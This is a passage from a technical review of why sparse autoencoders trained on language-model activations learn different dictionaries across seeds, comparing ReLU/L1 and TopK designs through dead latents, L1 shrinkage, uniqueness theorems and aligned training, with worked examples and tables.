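Song and colleagues also split the matched pairs by how often they activate, using the lower of the two latents' rates as the rate of the pair. For the TopK SAE on Pythia, they report:

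| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
| 2.4 to 54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54.1 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

The bins contain 16,263 of the dictionary's 16,384 latents. If the other 121 are dead, the TopK SAE, trained without any auxiliary loss, had fewer than 1% dead latents.

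Even the rarest group of TopK latents, which would activate on only 50 to 1,200 tokens in a run of 500 million, has a mean cosine of 0.514, while the whole ReLU dictionary averages 0.474. If ReLU latents agreed as well as TopK latents of the same frequency, their average would exceed 0.5 even if they were all that rare. So some ReLU latents must be dead, or ReLU latents must agree less well than TopK latents of the same frequency. Song and colleagues plot agreement against frequency and find that it rises with frequency in both designs. They also find more ReLU latents in the lowest-frequency bins, where they add almost nothing to the average. They don't publish the ReLU counts per bin, which would show how much each cause contributes.

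Rare latents can agree poorly across seeds without being dead. Song and colleagues showed this with TopK SAEs on synthetic data in which some groups of features were much more common than others, roughly as words are in text. The SAE had 80 latents for 800 features in ten groups. The number of latents per group grew as about the 1.4th power of the group's probability, so a group that appeared twice as often got about 2.6 times as many latents. The rare groups got too few latents to cover their features, so different runs can learn different features. An auxiliary loss would not help, because the dictionary is too small.

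### The ReLU SAEs on GPT-2

A dead latent with a random column counts as unstable because it has no neighbour above 0.7 in any other run. Only 0.3% and 0.6% of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' two ReLU settings were unstable, so very few can have died early in training, whereas the Pythia SAEs would have had to lose thousands.

The auxiliary loss may be the reason. Gerasimov and colleagues describe it as part of the general set-up for all their SAEs, so they probably used it for the ReLU ones too, but they don't say so explicitly.

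Their definition of dead is also unusually broad. They count a latent as dead after 20 batches without an activation, or about 164,000 tokens, which is a small fraction of Gao and colleagues' limit. If activations are spread evenly through the text, a latent that activates 2.4 times per million tokens would count as dead about two-thirds of the time. The auxiliary loss therefore also trains latents that are merely rare, which agree least across seeds in Song and colleagues' table. This could raise agreement on GPT-2 even if few latents would have died without the auxiliary loss.

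Dead latents don't explain why TopK reproduces less well than ReLU across seeds on GPT-2, because most of the unstable TopK latents, the ones that differ from run to run, are alive. The main TopK SAE has at least 1,300 unstable latents. For 1,020 of them, a language model wrote descriptions that predicted their activations with more than 70% accuracy, so those latents must activate.

### Feature starvation

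Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace dead latents to the geometry of the dictionary. For a fixed dictionary, the best code for an input is the set of latent values that minimizes the squared error plus the L1 penalty. Statisticians solve this problem, called the LASSO, iteratively, whereas an SAE's encoder approximates the answer in one step, with a matrix multiplication and a ReLU.

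The encoder has difficulty approximating the ideal codes when columns are nearly parallel. Take two unit columns 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) apart and a small penalty. An input along the first column has a code close to (1, 0), and an input along the second has a code close to (0, 1). The inputs differ by 0.1 and the codes by about 1.4, so the encoder must magnify the difference fourteenfold. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that gradient descent does not normally produce weights large enough for this, and that training instead pushes the pre-activations of such latents below zero, where they stay. They prove results about how stable the ideal codes are, but they do not prove that unstable codes lead to dead latents.

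Their remedy is an adaptive elastic net, a method from statistics that combines two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i z_i + \lambda_2 \|z\|_2^2$$

The squared penalty is lower when similar columns share a value. It is $0.5\lambda_2$ for two latents at 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ for one latent at 1. The code then moves gradually from one column to the other instead of jumping. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that the code can change by at most $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$ times the change in the input. They set $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$ on Llama 3.1 8B, which gives a limit of about 35, so the fourteenfold change in the example would still be possible.

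The formula for the weights $w_i$ divides a reference activation by the latent's own average activation, raises the result to a power, and keeps the weight between 0.01 and 10. Strongly active latents therefore get a small penalty and nearly silent ones a penalty up to ten times the normal size, which should kill latents rather than save them. Chaudhry and colleagues keep the weights uniform for the first 4,000 steps to prevent this. But they explain their SAE's greater use of its dictionary by claiming that the weights penalize highly active latents more, which is the opposite of what their formula does. The squared penalty may be the main reason the SAE uses more of its dictionary.

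They compared the method with TopK on the residual streams of Pythia 70M (4,096 latents, three seeds) and Llama 3.1 8B (131,072 latents). Neither SAE used resampling or an auxiliary loss.

| Model | Target L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | EV, TopK | EV, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
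| Pythia 70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The elastic net kept more latents alive in every setting except the sparsest one on Pythia, but it always reconstructed less well. On Llama at an L0 of about 32, it explained less than half as much variance as TopK.

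Chaudhry and colleagues also report that TopK learns near-duplicate latents. The two most similar columns had a cosine of 0.99 on Pythia and 1.00 on Llama, but that is only one pair in each case. On Pythia at an L0 of about 32, nine in ten TopK columns had a nearest neighbour with a cosine below 0.33, compared with 0.63 for the elastic net. By this measure, the elastic net is more redundant than TopK on Pythia but less redundant on Llama. The tables mark higher values of this measure as better on Pythia and lower values as better on Llama. The evidence that TopK leaves much of its dictionary unused is stronger than the evidence that it learns duplicates.

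These numbers are for TopK SAEs without remedies, so they don't show how many latents a plain L1 SAE loses. The loss also depends heavily on the set-up. Without an auxiliary loss, a TopK SAE lost at most about 1% of its latents in Song and colleagues' work on Pythia and more than 80% on Llama in this study, which used a different learning rate and dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose's Llama SAEs cannot have lost that many, since 30% of their latents had a match in the other run.

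Chaudhry and colleagues trained three seeds per setting on Pythia 70M but didn't measure agreement across them. That would be easy to compute and would show whether keeping latents alive makes dictionaries more repeatable. It may not, because a revived latent may learn a different feature in each run.

### Isolating the effect of dead latents

The easiest test is to rerun Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs on Pythia 160M from their public code, count the latents that activate in each run, drop the dead ones, and match the rest again. If PW-MCC among the live latents rose from 0.474 to about 0.8, dead latents would account for the gap with TopK. If it rose only to 0.6, most of the gap would need another cause. The count should use more than one threshold, because published definitions of a dead latent range from about 164,000 tokens without an activation to as many as 50 million, the upper end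 of Chaudhry and colleagues' window. The TopK SAEs should be filtered and matched again in the same way.

That test can't show what the dead latents would have learned if they had stayed alive. Finding out would require training the ReLU SAEs with and without the auxiliary loss, from the same seeds and with $\lambda$ adjusted to give the same L0. PW-MCC over the whole dictionary would rise towards TopK's if the revived latents learned the same features in every run, but would hardly change, despite fewer dead latents, if they learned different features each time. Removing the auxiliary loss from the ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 would also test this explanation. If it is right, their unstable fraction should rise well above 0.6%.

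## Shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty

Even if dead latents were revived, the L1 penalty would still make the activations of live latents too low. But the agreement scores compare the directions of decoder columns, so it is not obvious that this shrinkage affects the scores.

### One latent

Suppose an input contains an amount $a$ of one feature, a latent's unit-length column points exactly along that feature, and no other latent is active. The loss is

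$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The loss $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ has derivative $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, which is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the latent's activation $z$ is 0.8. The loss is then 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36, compared with 0.40 at the correct value of 1. Near the correct value, lowering $z$ slightly barely changes the squared error but reduces the penalty in proportion to the decrease.

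The L1 penalty reduces every activation by the same amount, $\lambda/2$, down to a minimum of zero. If $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 10 has an activation of 9.8, which is a negligible loss, but one of strength 0.3 has an activation of only 0.1, and any feature weaker than 0.2 has an activation of zero.

Statisticians have known for decades that L1 penalties cause shrinkage. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace the effect to Tibshirani's 1996 work on L1 penalties. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, described it in SAEs under the name feature suppression. They trained ReLU SAEs on all six layers of Pythia 70M and found that the average ratio of the reconstruction's length to the original activation's length was between 0.84 and 0.89 on the first five layers and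 close to 1 on the last.

A short reconstruction could also mean that the SAE has missed some features entirely. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, separated this cause from shrinkage with a test that Gao and colleagues devised. Bal trained SAEs on a toy model that compresses 32 synthetic features into 8 numbers, then kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed on 5,000 new inputs and refitted only the latents' values to minimize the squared error. The L1 SAE's values rose by 22.5% on average, while those of a TopK SAE with similar sparsity fell by 0.05%. Refitting reduced the error by 91.2% for the L1 SAE and 64.8% for the TopK SAE, so the TopK SAE's values were also imprecise, but not consistently too low.

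### Two latents active together

Now let an input contain amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$ of two features whose columns have a cosine of $\rho$. Setting both derivatives to zero gives the same shortfall for each latent, provided both stay active:

$$a_i - z_i = \frac{\lambda}{2(1 + \rho)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$ and both features at strength 1:

| Cosine of the two columns | Shortfall of each latent | Value of each latent |
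|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

When the decoder columns of two latents overlap, each latent makes up part of the other's shortfall, so both activations can be closer to correct. When the columns point partly in opposite directions, each latent cancels some of the other's contribution, and the shortfall grows.

With three or more active latents, the shortfalls can differ, and some can be negative. Suppose a middle column has a cosine of 0.6 with each of two outer columns, which are orthogonal to each other. If the features are strong enough to keep all three latents active, the two outer activations are 0.29 too low and the middle one is 0.14 too high. The penalty shifts activation to the middle latent because its column overlaps with both others, so it can replace part of both outer activations at a lower total loss.

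### From magnitudes to directions

Two SAEs with identical columns would have a PW-MCC of 1 even if their values were badly shrunken, so shrinkage can lower agreement only if it changes which columns the SAEs learn.

The L1 penalty removes weak features, because a feature that never exceeds $\lambda/2$ leaves its latent dead. In Wright and Sharkey's loss, which averages the squared error over the 512 activation dimensions, the cut-off is 0.002 × 512 / 2, or about 0.51. It is the same for every seed, so different runs should lose much the same features and differ mainly in the columns of their dead latents.

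The decoder may also compensate for low latent values. Longer columns don't help in either the usual ReLU SAE or Song and colleagues' version, so the decoder can only change the columns' direction. If two features at right angles are active together at strength 1, the SAE leaves 0.2 of each unexplained, and the gradient tilts each latent's column towards the other feature. Suppose an SAE has one latent for each of these features, and each feature also occurs alone equally often. If 10% of the inputs containing either feature contain both, the loss is lowest when each column is tilted by about 2 degrees. At 30%, the best tilt is about 7 degrees.

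Features that usually occur together can end up merged. One column halfway between the two represents both with a single latent at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ before shrinkage, whereas separate latents need a total of 2. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the losses are:

| Dictionary | Both features present | Only feature 1 | Only feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column per feature | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Merged column and feature 1's column | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.74 |

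If feature 2 never occurs alone, the merged dictionary is better on some inputs and worse on none. This happens in feature absorption, where, according to *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the specific latent also encodes the general feature. The same dictionary is then best for every seed, even though it doesn't match the true features.

If each feature occurs alone equally often, merging has a drawback, but it still lowers the total loss once the features share more than about two thirds of their inputs. The SAE could then keep either feature 1's column or feature 2's beside the merged one, with exactly the same loss. Two seeds that end up with different options have a PW-MCC of 0.71. But with nearest-neighbour matching and a cut-off of 0.7, both latents still count as found, because the merged column has a cosine of 0.707 with each of the original features.

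A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ gains nothing by merging these features, since separate columns reconstruct every input exactly. With $k = 1$ it can gain by merging them, and Song and colleagues give merging as one reason recovery fell steeply when $k$ was too small. The L1 penalty rewards merging even when the SAE could activate more latents on each input. Merged columns don't prove shrinkage, because *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that correlated features also cause problems in SAEs with too few latents, and that these problems get worse as the SAE gets narrower.

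### The same error in every run

Shrinkage is mainly a bias, an error that all runs share because the penalty, the data and the language model stay the same when the seed changes. If two columns tilt by 7 degrees in every run, the runs agree perfectly despite the error. The penalty adds variance, meaning disagreement between seeds, only where it leaves several dictionaries equally or almost equally good, as in the symmetric merging example.

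Shrinkage alone should make runs agree with each other more closely than with the true features. Song and colleagues' small synthetic test did not show this for ReLU, where the two scores ended about equal. However, both scores were so close to chance that an error shared between runs would be hard to see.

Shrinkage also looks too small to have caused that failure. If Song and colleagues used an L1 coefficient of 0.1, as in their later synthetic experiments, the shortfall with one latent would be 0.05. About 96% of the feature values they drew are larger than that in absolute value.

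Song and colleagues also call PW-MCC a practical lower bound on recovery, because runs in their synthetic experiments agreed with each other no better than they agreed with the true features. Most of those experiments used TopK SAEs, which have no penalty that could push every run towards the same wrong columns, so it would be risky to assume that the bound holds for an L1 SAE.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that ReLU autoencoders trained on GPT-2 had high agreement across seeds but weaker reconstruction, which is what a shared bias would produce. They suggest that a penalty can raise agreement by reducing the number of nearly equivalent solutions. If so, the L1 term could make the columns more repeatable while making the values less accurate. Because GPT-2's true features are unknown, the 81% of ReLU latents that are stable could be correct directions or the same merged ones each time.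 Comparing them with the stable TopK latents would help to tell which, since TopK has no shrinkage, but Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability only between runs of the same design.

Choi and colleagues' synthetic data can't be used to test whether the L1 penalty merges features that are often active together, because the features in that data were active independently and no pair was frequent.

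In Bal's toy model, where some features share directions, stronger L1 penalties gave better columns. Bal tested the 22 features that the toy model represents well and counted a feature as recovered if some column had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with it. The L1 SAEs recovered 15% of these features at the weakest penalty and 77% at the strongest, even though the strongest penalty shrinks the values most. The sparser code evidently helped more than the shrinkage hurt. At an L0 of 8 to 9, L1 recovered 27% and TopK 23%, although the TopK SAE's error was almost nine times lower. At an L0 of about 4, TopK recovered all 22 features in each of three seeds, and the L1 columns were worse.

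Results from real language models are another reason to doubt that shrinkage drives disagreement between seeds. Wright and Sharkey found that shrinkage is worst in latents that activate often but weakly. Yet in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs on Pythia 160M, the latents that activate most often agree best across seeds. Frequent latents also get more training data, which may hide some harm from shrinkage, but that harm can't be large enough to reverse the trend.

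### Correcting the values after training

Wright and Sharkey tried to correct shrinkage by fine-tuning a trained SAE without the penalty. They froze the encoder so that the same latents stayed active. When they trained the encoder without the penalty, many more latents became active on each input. They gave each latent a multiplier for its value, and trained either the multipliers alone or the multipliers and the decoder together. Training both lowered the squared error by 8.8% on average. It also removed 24% of the increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text) caused by replacing the activations with the SAE's output.

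If the same fine-tuning worked equally well on the GPT-2 ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62, its unexplained variance would fall from 16.7% to about 15.2%, closing only a quarter of its gap with TopK at similar sparsity. This estimate may understate the role of shrinkage, because a multiplier cannot add the same amount back to strong and weak activations. Bal's refit, which adjusts each value on each input, removed far more of the error, though in a much simpler setting.

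Training only the multipliers can't change any agreement score based on decoder columns, since it leaves their directions alone. Training the decoder can, but in Wright and Sharkey's experiment the mean cosine between a column before and after fine-tuning was 0.983, an angle of about 11 degrees. If the penalty had rotated the columns by that much in unrelated directions in two runs, a pair that would otherwise match perfectly would still have a cosine of about 0.97. Rotations this small can't explain an average of 0.474. The estimate covers only changes possible with a frozen encoder, so it does not rule out larger effects earlier in training, such as merging.

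Neither Wright and Sharkey nor Bal measured agreement across seeds before and after correcting for shrinkage. Song and colleagues compared the agreement of designs with and without an ordinary L1 penalty, but did not measure shrinkage.

### Annealed penalties

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduced p-annealing, which reduces shrinkage during training by replacing the L1 term with $\lambda \sum_i z_i^p$ and gradually lowering $p$ from 1 to a smaller value, such as 0.2. The penalty's pull on a latent is $\lambda p z^{p-1}$, which gets weaker as the latent's value rises. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and $p = 0.2$, the latent from the one-latent example would have a value of 0.96 instead of 0.80. For a latent at 0.1, the pull is about 1.3 times as strong as under L1, so weak latents are more likely to fall to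 zero. The method also adjusts $\lambda$ as $p$ falls, so these numbers only illustrate the shape of the penalty. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) instead proposed a gated design that applies the penalty only to the part of the encoder that detects features, not to the part that sets their values.

Song and colleagues trained p-annealed SAEs with the same data and seeds as their ReLU and TopK ones:

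| PW-MCC | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.474 | 0.572 |
| P-annealed | 0.611 | 0.573 |
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |

Annealing the L1 penalty closes 40% of the gap between ReLU and TopK on Pythia but almost none of it on Gemma. The best starting penalty on both models was the largest of the six tested, so a larger one might have raised the score on either model.

The gain on Pythia may not come from less shrinkage. A penalty with $p$ below 1 also changes how many latents are active and which ones survive, and Song and colleagues do not report the L0 of the SAEs they compared. If shrinkage generally caused much of the disagreement between seeds, annealing should have helped on Gemma too, unless it failed to reduce shrinkage there.

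## Uniqueness of the solution and the difficulty of reaching it

Two runs can disagree because several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, or because one dictionary fits best and training does not always reach it. Song and colleagues use a uniqueness theorem to argue that two perfectly trained TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the TopK activation function makes separate runs more likely to reach different solutions.

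### The uniqueness theorem

Let $A$ be a dictionary with $n$ columns. A code is a list of $n$ latent values, and it is $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of them are non-zero. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition at $k$ if no two different $k$-sparse codes give the same reconstruction:

$$Af = Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' \qquad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } f, f'$$

Equivalently, every set of $2k$ columns must be linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The four-column dictionary from the worked example fails this condition for $k = 2$. Its third column, (0.6, 0.8), is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, so the codes (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) produce the same vector. The dictionary meets the condition for $k = 1$ because no two of its columns are multiples of each other.

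The condition requires any $2k$ columns to be linearly independent, which is possible in $d$ dimensions only if $2k \le d$. Most SAEs are far below this limit. With $d = 768$ and $k = 20$, any 40 columns must be independent, and randomly drawn columns are independent with probability one. But the largest $k$ in Song and colleagues' sweep on Pythia was 640, where the limit on $k$ is 384. Their synthetic sweep of $k$ had 8 active features in 8 dimensions, where the limit is 4.

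They adapt the theorem from a 2015 paper by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer. For each $k$, there is a set of

$$N = k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

$k$-sparse codes $f_1, \dots, f_N$ with the following property. Suppose that $A$ and $A'$ both satisfy the spark condition and that both reconstruct the same $N$ activation vectors exactly, $A$ from the codes $f_i$ and $A'$ from some other $k$-sparse codes $f'_i$. Then

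$$A' = APD, \qquad f'_i = D^{-1}P^{\top}f_i$$

where $P$ reorders the columns and $D$ rescales them. The two dictionaries are the same apart from order and scale, and their PW-MCC is 1.

A TopK SAE has $k$-sparse codes by construction, and training pushes its reconstruction error towards zero. Song and colleagues obtain the spark condition from what they call the round-trip property, which requires that decoding any $k$-sparse code $f$ and encoding the result returns $f$. If $E$ is the encoder and $A$ is the decoder matrix, this means $E(Af) = f$.

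The proof is by contradiction. If the spark condition fails, some non-zero $h$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries has $Ah = 0$. We can split those entries into two groups of at most $k$ and write $h = f - f'$, where $f$ holds one group and $f'$ holds the other with its signs reversed. Then $f$ and $f'$ are different codes, but $Af = Af'$, so they decode to the same vector. The round-trip property requires the encoder to return both codes for that vector, but it returns only one.

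The round-trip property would hold if the SAE had zero reconstruction error and its encoder produced every $k$-sparse code for some training input (reachability). If $E(x) = f$ and the SAE reconstructs $x$ exactly, then $Af = x$, so $E(Af) = f$.

### Checking the conditions

The theorem requires far more data than either of Song and colleagues' experiments supplied:

| | Synthetic test | Pythia 160M |
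|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16 | 16,384 |
| $k$ | 3 | 20 |
| Ways to choose the active latents | 560 | about $8 \times 10^{65}$ |
| Codes in the theorem, $N$ | 940,800 | about $10^{133}$ |
| Training samples | 50,000 | 500 million |

$N$ codes are enough to guarantee uniqueness, but far fewer may also be enough, so having fewer than $N$ does not prove that the dictionaries are not unique. The synthetic TopK SAEs recovered the true directions almost perfectly (0.97) from about $N/19$ codes. The theorem can't explain this result, though, because its conditions did not hold.

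No finite dataset can satisfy reachability, because latent values are real numbers and there are infinitely many $k$-sparse codes. Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify exact reachability on finite data, and treat varied training data as an approximation.

More basically, the round-trip property fails for some codes when $k \ge 2$ unless all the columns are at right angles to each other. The encoder in the proof takes the inner product of $x$ with each column and keeps the $k$ largest in absolute value. If the columns are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and both latents are 1, decoding gives (1.6, 0.8). The inner product of that vector with each column is 1.6, so the code (1, 1) comes back as (1.6, 1.6). A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 columns at right angles to each other, far fewer than 16,384.

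Training the encoder separately from the decoder doesn't help. For $k \ge 2$, the round-trip property then requires

$$W_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}} = I_n$$

where $I_n$ is the $n \times n$ identity matrix, which has rank $n$. The product on the left has rank at most $d$. So no TopK SAE with more latents than input dimensions has the round-trip property, unless $k = 1$.

For the same reason, an SAE that has learned the 16 true directions cannot reach zero error in the synthetic test. Those directions satisfy the spark condition with probability one, so each input has only one correct 3-sparse code. To reconstruct every input exactly, the encoder would have to return that code every time, which is the same round trip as before.

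The spark condition does not depend on the round trip, and ordinary dictionaries satisfy it easily. Perfect reconstruction is the difficult requirement. On GPT-2, the main TopK SAE of Gerasimov and colleagues left about 11% of the variance unexplained, and Song and colleagues state no version of the theorem for small errors. With errors allowed, the spark condition is too weak to single out one dictionary. Two columns 6 degrees apart satisfy it as well as two at right angles do, but if an exact reconstruction uses one of them at a latent value of 1, replacing it with the other adds only about 0.01 to the squared error.

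Uniqueness is also not specific to TopK, since the theorem covers any method that reconstructs exactly from $k$-sparse codes. An L1 SAE falls outside the theorem because its penalty always leaves some error, but its best dictionary may still be unique. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Yuchen Sun and Kejun Huang on the uniqueness of dictionaries learned with an L1 objective and an additional volume term.

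An older theorem bears on whether a TopK encoder chooses the right latents in the first place. Makhzani and Frey proved that, with the dictionary's own columns as encoder rows, the $k$ largest pre-activations belong to the truly active latents if

$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2z_1}$$

Here $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two columns, and $z_1$ and $z_k$ are the largest and smallest active values. For $k = 20$, the condition requires $\mu$ to be at most 0.025, even if all active values are equal. The Welch bound, a lower limit on $\mu$ for $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, is 0.035 for 16,384 columns in 768 dimensions, so no dictionary of this size can meet the condition. The encoder may still choose correctly on most inputs, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

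### More latents than features

The solution is also not unique, even with perfect reconstruction, when an SAE has more latents than the data has features. If 80 columns of a 160-column dictionary already reconstruct every input, the other 80 can point anywhere. In this setting, Song and colleagues found a recovery of 0.95 but an agreement between runs of only 0.77, a gap they attribute to "selection ambiguity".

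In a related experiment with 40 features and 160 latents, they ranked the latents by their similarity to the true features. The similarity stayed high well past the 40th latent, which means that many of the spare latents were extra approximations of true features, not noise. They also measured how often the latents that matched true features were the same ones that best matched another run. This overlap rose during training but never became complete.

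However, the recovery score of 0.95 averages over only the 80 latents matched to true features, while the agreement score of 0.77 averages over all 160. If columns from two runs each have a cosine of 0.95 with the same true direction and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.90. The other 80 latents would then average about 0.64. Most of the disagreement between runs could therefore come from the unmatched latents.

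Song and colleagues argue that frequent features can have spare latents even when the dictionary as a whole is too small. However, their fitted formula for how latents are divided does not predict this for their experiments with 80 latents and ten groups of 80 features. It gives the most frequent group about 36 latents when the frequencies are least skewed and about 61 when they are most skewed, both fewer than the group's 80 features. Spare latents should also make frequent features agree less across runs, but on Pythia the latents that activate most often agree best.

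The two designs also treat duplicates differently. If two latents have identical columns and the input contains one feature at strength 1, the loss under an L1 penalty is lowest when the two values add up to $1 - \lambda/2$, however that total is split. Under TopK, a split uses two of the $k$ places, which wastes one if another latent could use it. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that ReLU SAEs were among the designs with the most duplicates. When $k$ is larger than the number of active features, a split can use a spare place without raising the loss, and Song and colleagues expect near-duplicates in TopK SAEs too.

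Latents can be redundant without being copies of each other. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the TopK latents that differ from run to run span nearly the same low-dimensional subspace each time, so each run's set may be a different basis for that subspace.

### Convex codes and a discontinuous activation function

The theoretical case for ReLU is that finding the best code for a fixed dictionary under an L1 penalty, known as the LASSO, is a convex problem. The average of any two non-negative codes is also non-negative, and its loss is no higher than the average of their losses. Every local optimum is therefore a global optimum, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a worse solution.

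Finding the best code with at most $k$ active latents is a non-convex problem. With $k = 1$, the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), uses two latents. Makhzani and Frey describe L1 minimization as a convex relaxation, an easier problem solved in place of the original.

Convexity helps less than this suggests because an SAE learns the dictionary and the codes together, and that joint problem isn't convex for either TopK or ReLU. For example, swapping the dictionary columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives an equally good dictionary, but averaging the two versions gives (0.5, 0.5) in both columns, which can reconstruct only inputs along that line. The SAE's encoder also only approximates the best code. Choi and colleagues' encoder-free method optimizes the code for each input under an L1 penalty, but its runs still agreed poorly on Pythia 160M. Solving the convex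 part properly therefore does not guarantee a repeatable dictionary.

ReLU and TopK also differ in how the loss responds to a small change in the weights. When a ReLU latent drops from 0.001 to 0, the reconstruction changes by only 0.001. In a TopK SAE, the reconstruction and the loss can jump when a small change alters which latents are active. In the worked example with $k = 2$, suppose latent 1 is at 3.0, latent 2 has fallen to 0.801 and latent 3 has risen to 0.800. Latents 1 and 2 are active, the reconstruction is about (3.0, 0.8), and the squared error is 0.73. If latent 2 falls to 0.799, latent 3 replaces it, the reconstruction becomes about (3.48, 0.64), and the error rises to 0.95.

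The gradient does not reflect the jump, because it depends only on the latents that are active at the time. It also cannot pull in a latent that narrowly misses the top $k$, as the worked example showed. In their conclusion, Paulo and Belrose suggest that this discontinuity may make the nonconvexity worse and explain why TopK SAEs depend more on the seed, but they do not test the idea.

### Evidence on the discontinuity

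BatchTopK also keeps only the largest activations, so it has similar jumps, and it is almost exactly as stable as TopK on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that seed dependence comes mainly from the hard limit on active latents, whether the limit applies to each token or to a whole batch. Their result is consistent with the discontinuity argument, but both designs also lack an L1 penalty, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the jumps from the effect of removing the penalty.

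HierarchicalTopK also selects the largest activations, yet it was much more stable than TopK on GPT-2. This is evidence against the jumps being the main cause of TopK's instability.

The missing gradient for latents outside the top k is also a doubtful explanation for TopK's lower stability on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues used an auxiliary loss that trains latents inactive for more than 20 batches, so few latents can go without a gradient for long, but TopK was still less stable than ReLU.

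Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment with a pooled dictionary suggests that part of the disagreement between seeds comes from the TopK objective itself. The pooled dictionary reconstructed about as well as an ordinary one, so the objective does have good solutions made mostly of repeatable latents. But the brief training after pooling moved some latents towards directions that reappear less often. They take this as a sign that less repeatable directions can be useful for reconstruction. If so, a better optimizer would not remove all of the disagreement.

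A training schedule from Makhzani and Frey would test the role of the missing gradient more directly. To prevent dead units when training on handwritten digits with a target of $k = 15$, they started with $k = 100$ and lowered it steadily over the first half of training, which gave every hidden unit a good chance of being selected early on. If early selection also makes chance differences between seeds permanent, the same schedule should make TopK dictionaries agree more, and testing it requires only ordinary training runs.

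### Aligning the encoder with the decoder

Some disagreement may arise because, in both ReLU and TopK SAEs, a latent's encoder row and decoder column can point in different directions. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) defines a latent's alignment score as the inner product of the two. In pretrained SAEs for Pythia, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, many latents scored close to 1 and a substantial group scored close to 0. In one Pythia SAE, latents with higher scores tended to have closer matches in a second, larger dictionary (correlation 0.65).

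Their method fixes every latent's score at 1. If $v_i$ is the decoder column and $t_i$ is a freely trainable vector, the encoder row is

$$w_i = t_i + \frac{1 - t_i \cdot v_i}{\|v_i\|_2^2}\,v_i$$

For $v_i$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $t_i$ = (1, 0), the inner product is 0.6, so the formula adds 0.4$v_i$ to $t_i$. The resulting row is (1.24, 0.32), whose inner product with $v_i$ is 1. In terms of the round-trip property, aligned training sets the diagonal entries of $W_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}}$ to 1. This is possible at any width, whereas setting all the other entries to zero is not.

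Brzozowski and Chung trained TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and $k = 20$ on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The aligned SAEs agreed more across seeds than standard ones throughout training, as measured by mean maximum cosine similarity, and the gap appeared early. In the caption of their plot, they report an improvement for ReLU as well, but they discuss only the TopK curves and give no final scores. The results therefore do not show whether TopK or ReLU gains more from alignment, or whether alignment changes which one reproduces better.

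Brzozowski and Chung's result shows that TopK SAEs can become more repeatable while their activation function stays discontinuous. They attribute the gain to the smaller set of weights that training can reach, but faster learning could also explain it. Their standard training run used 50 million tokens, a tenth of what Song and colleagues used, and Lim and colleagues found that agreement between TopK SAEs rises steeply between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. A method that only speeds up learning would look more stable at 50 million tokens and might lose that advantage with longer training.

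For ReLU, any gain from alignment could also come from keeping latents alive. About 20% of the latents in Brzozowski and Chung's standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents were dead, and alignment reduced this to almost none. They trained on the same layers of Pythia and Gemma as Song and colleagues, so it would be easy to check how much aligned ReLU SAEs narrow the PW-MCC gap there.

### A guarantee about training

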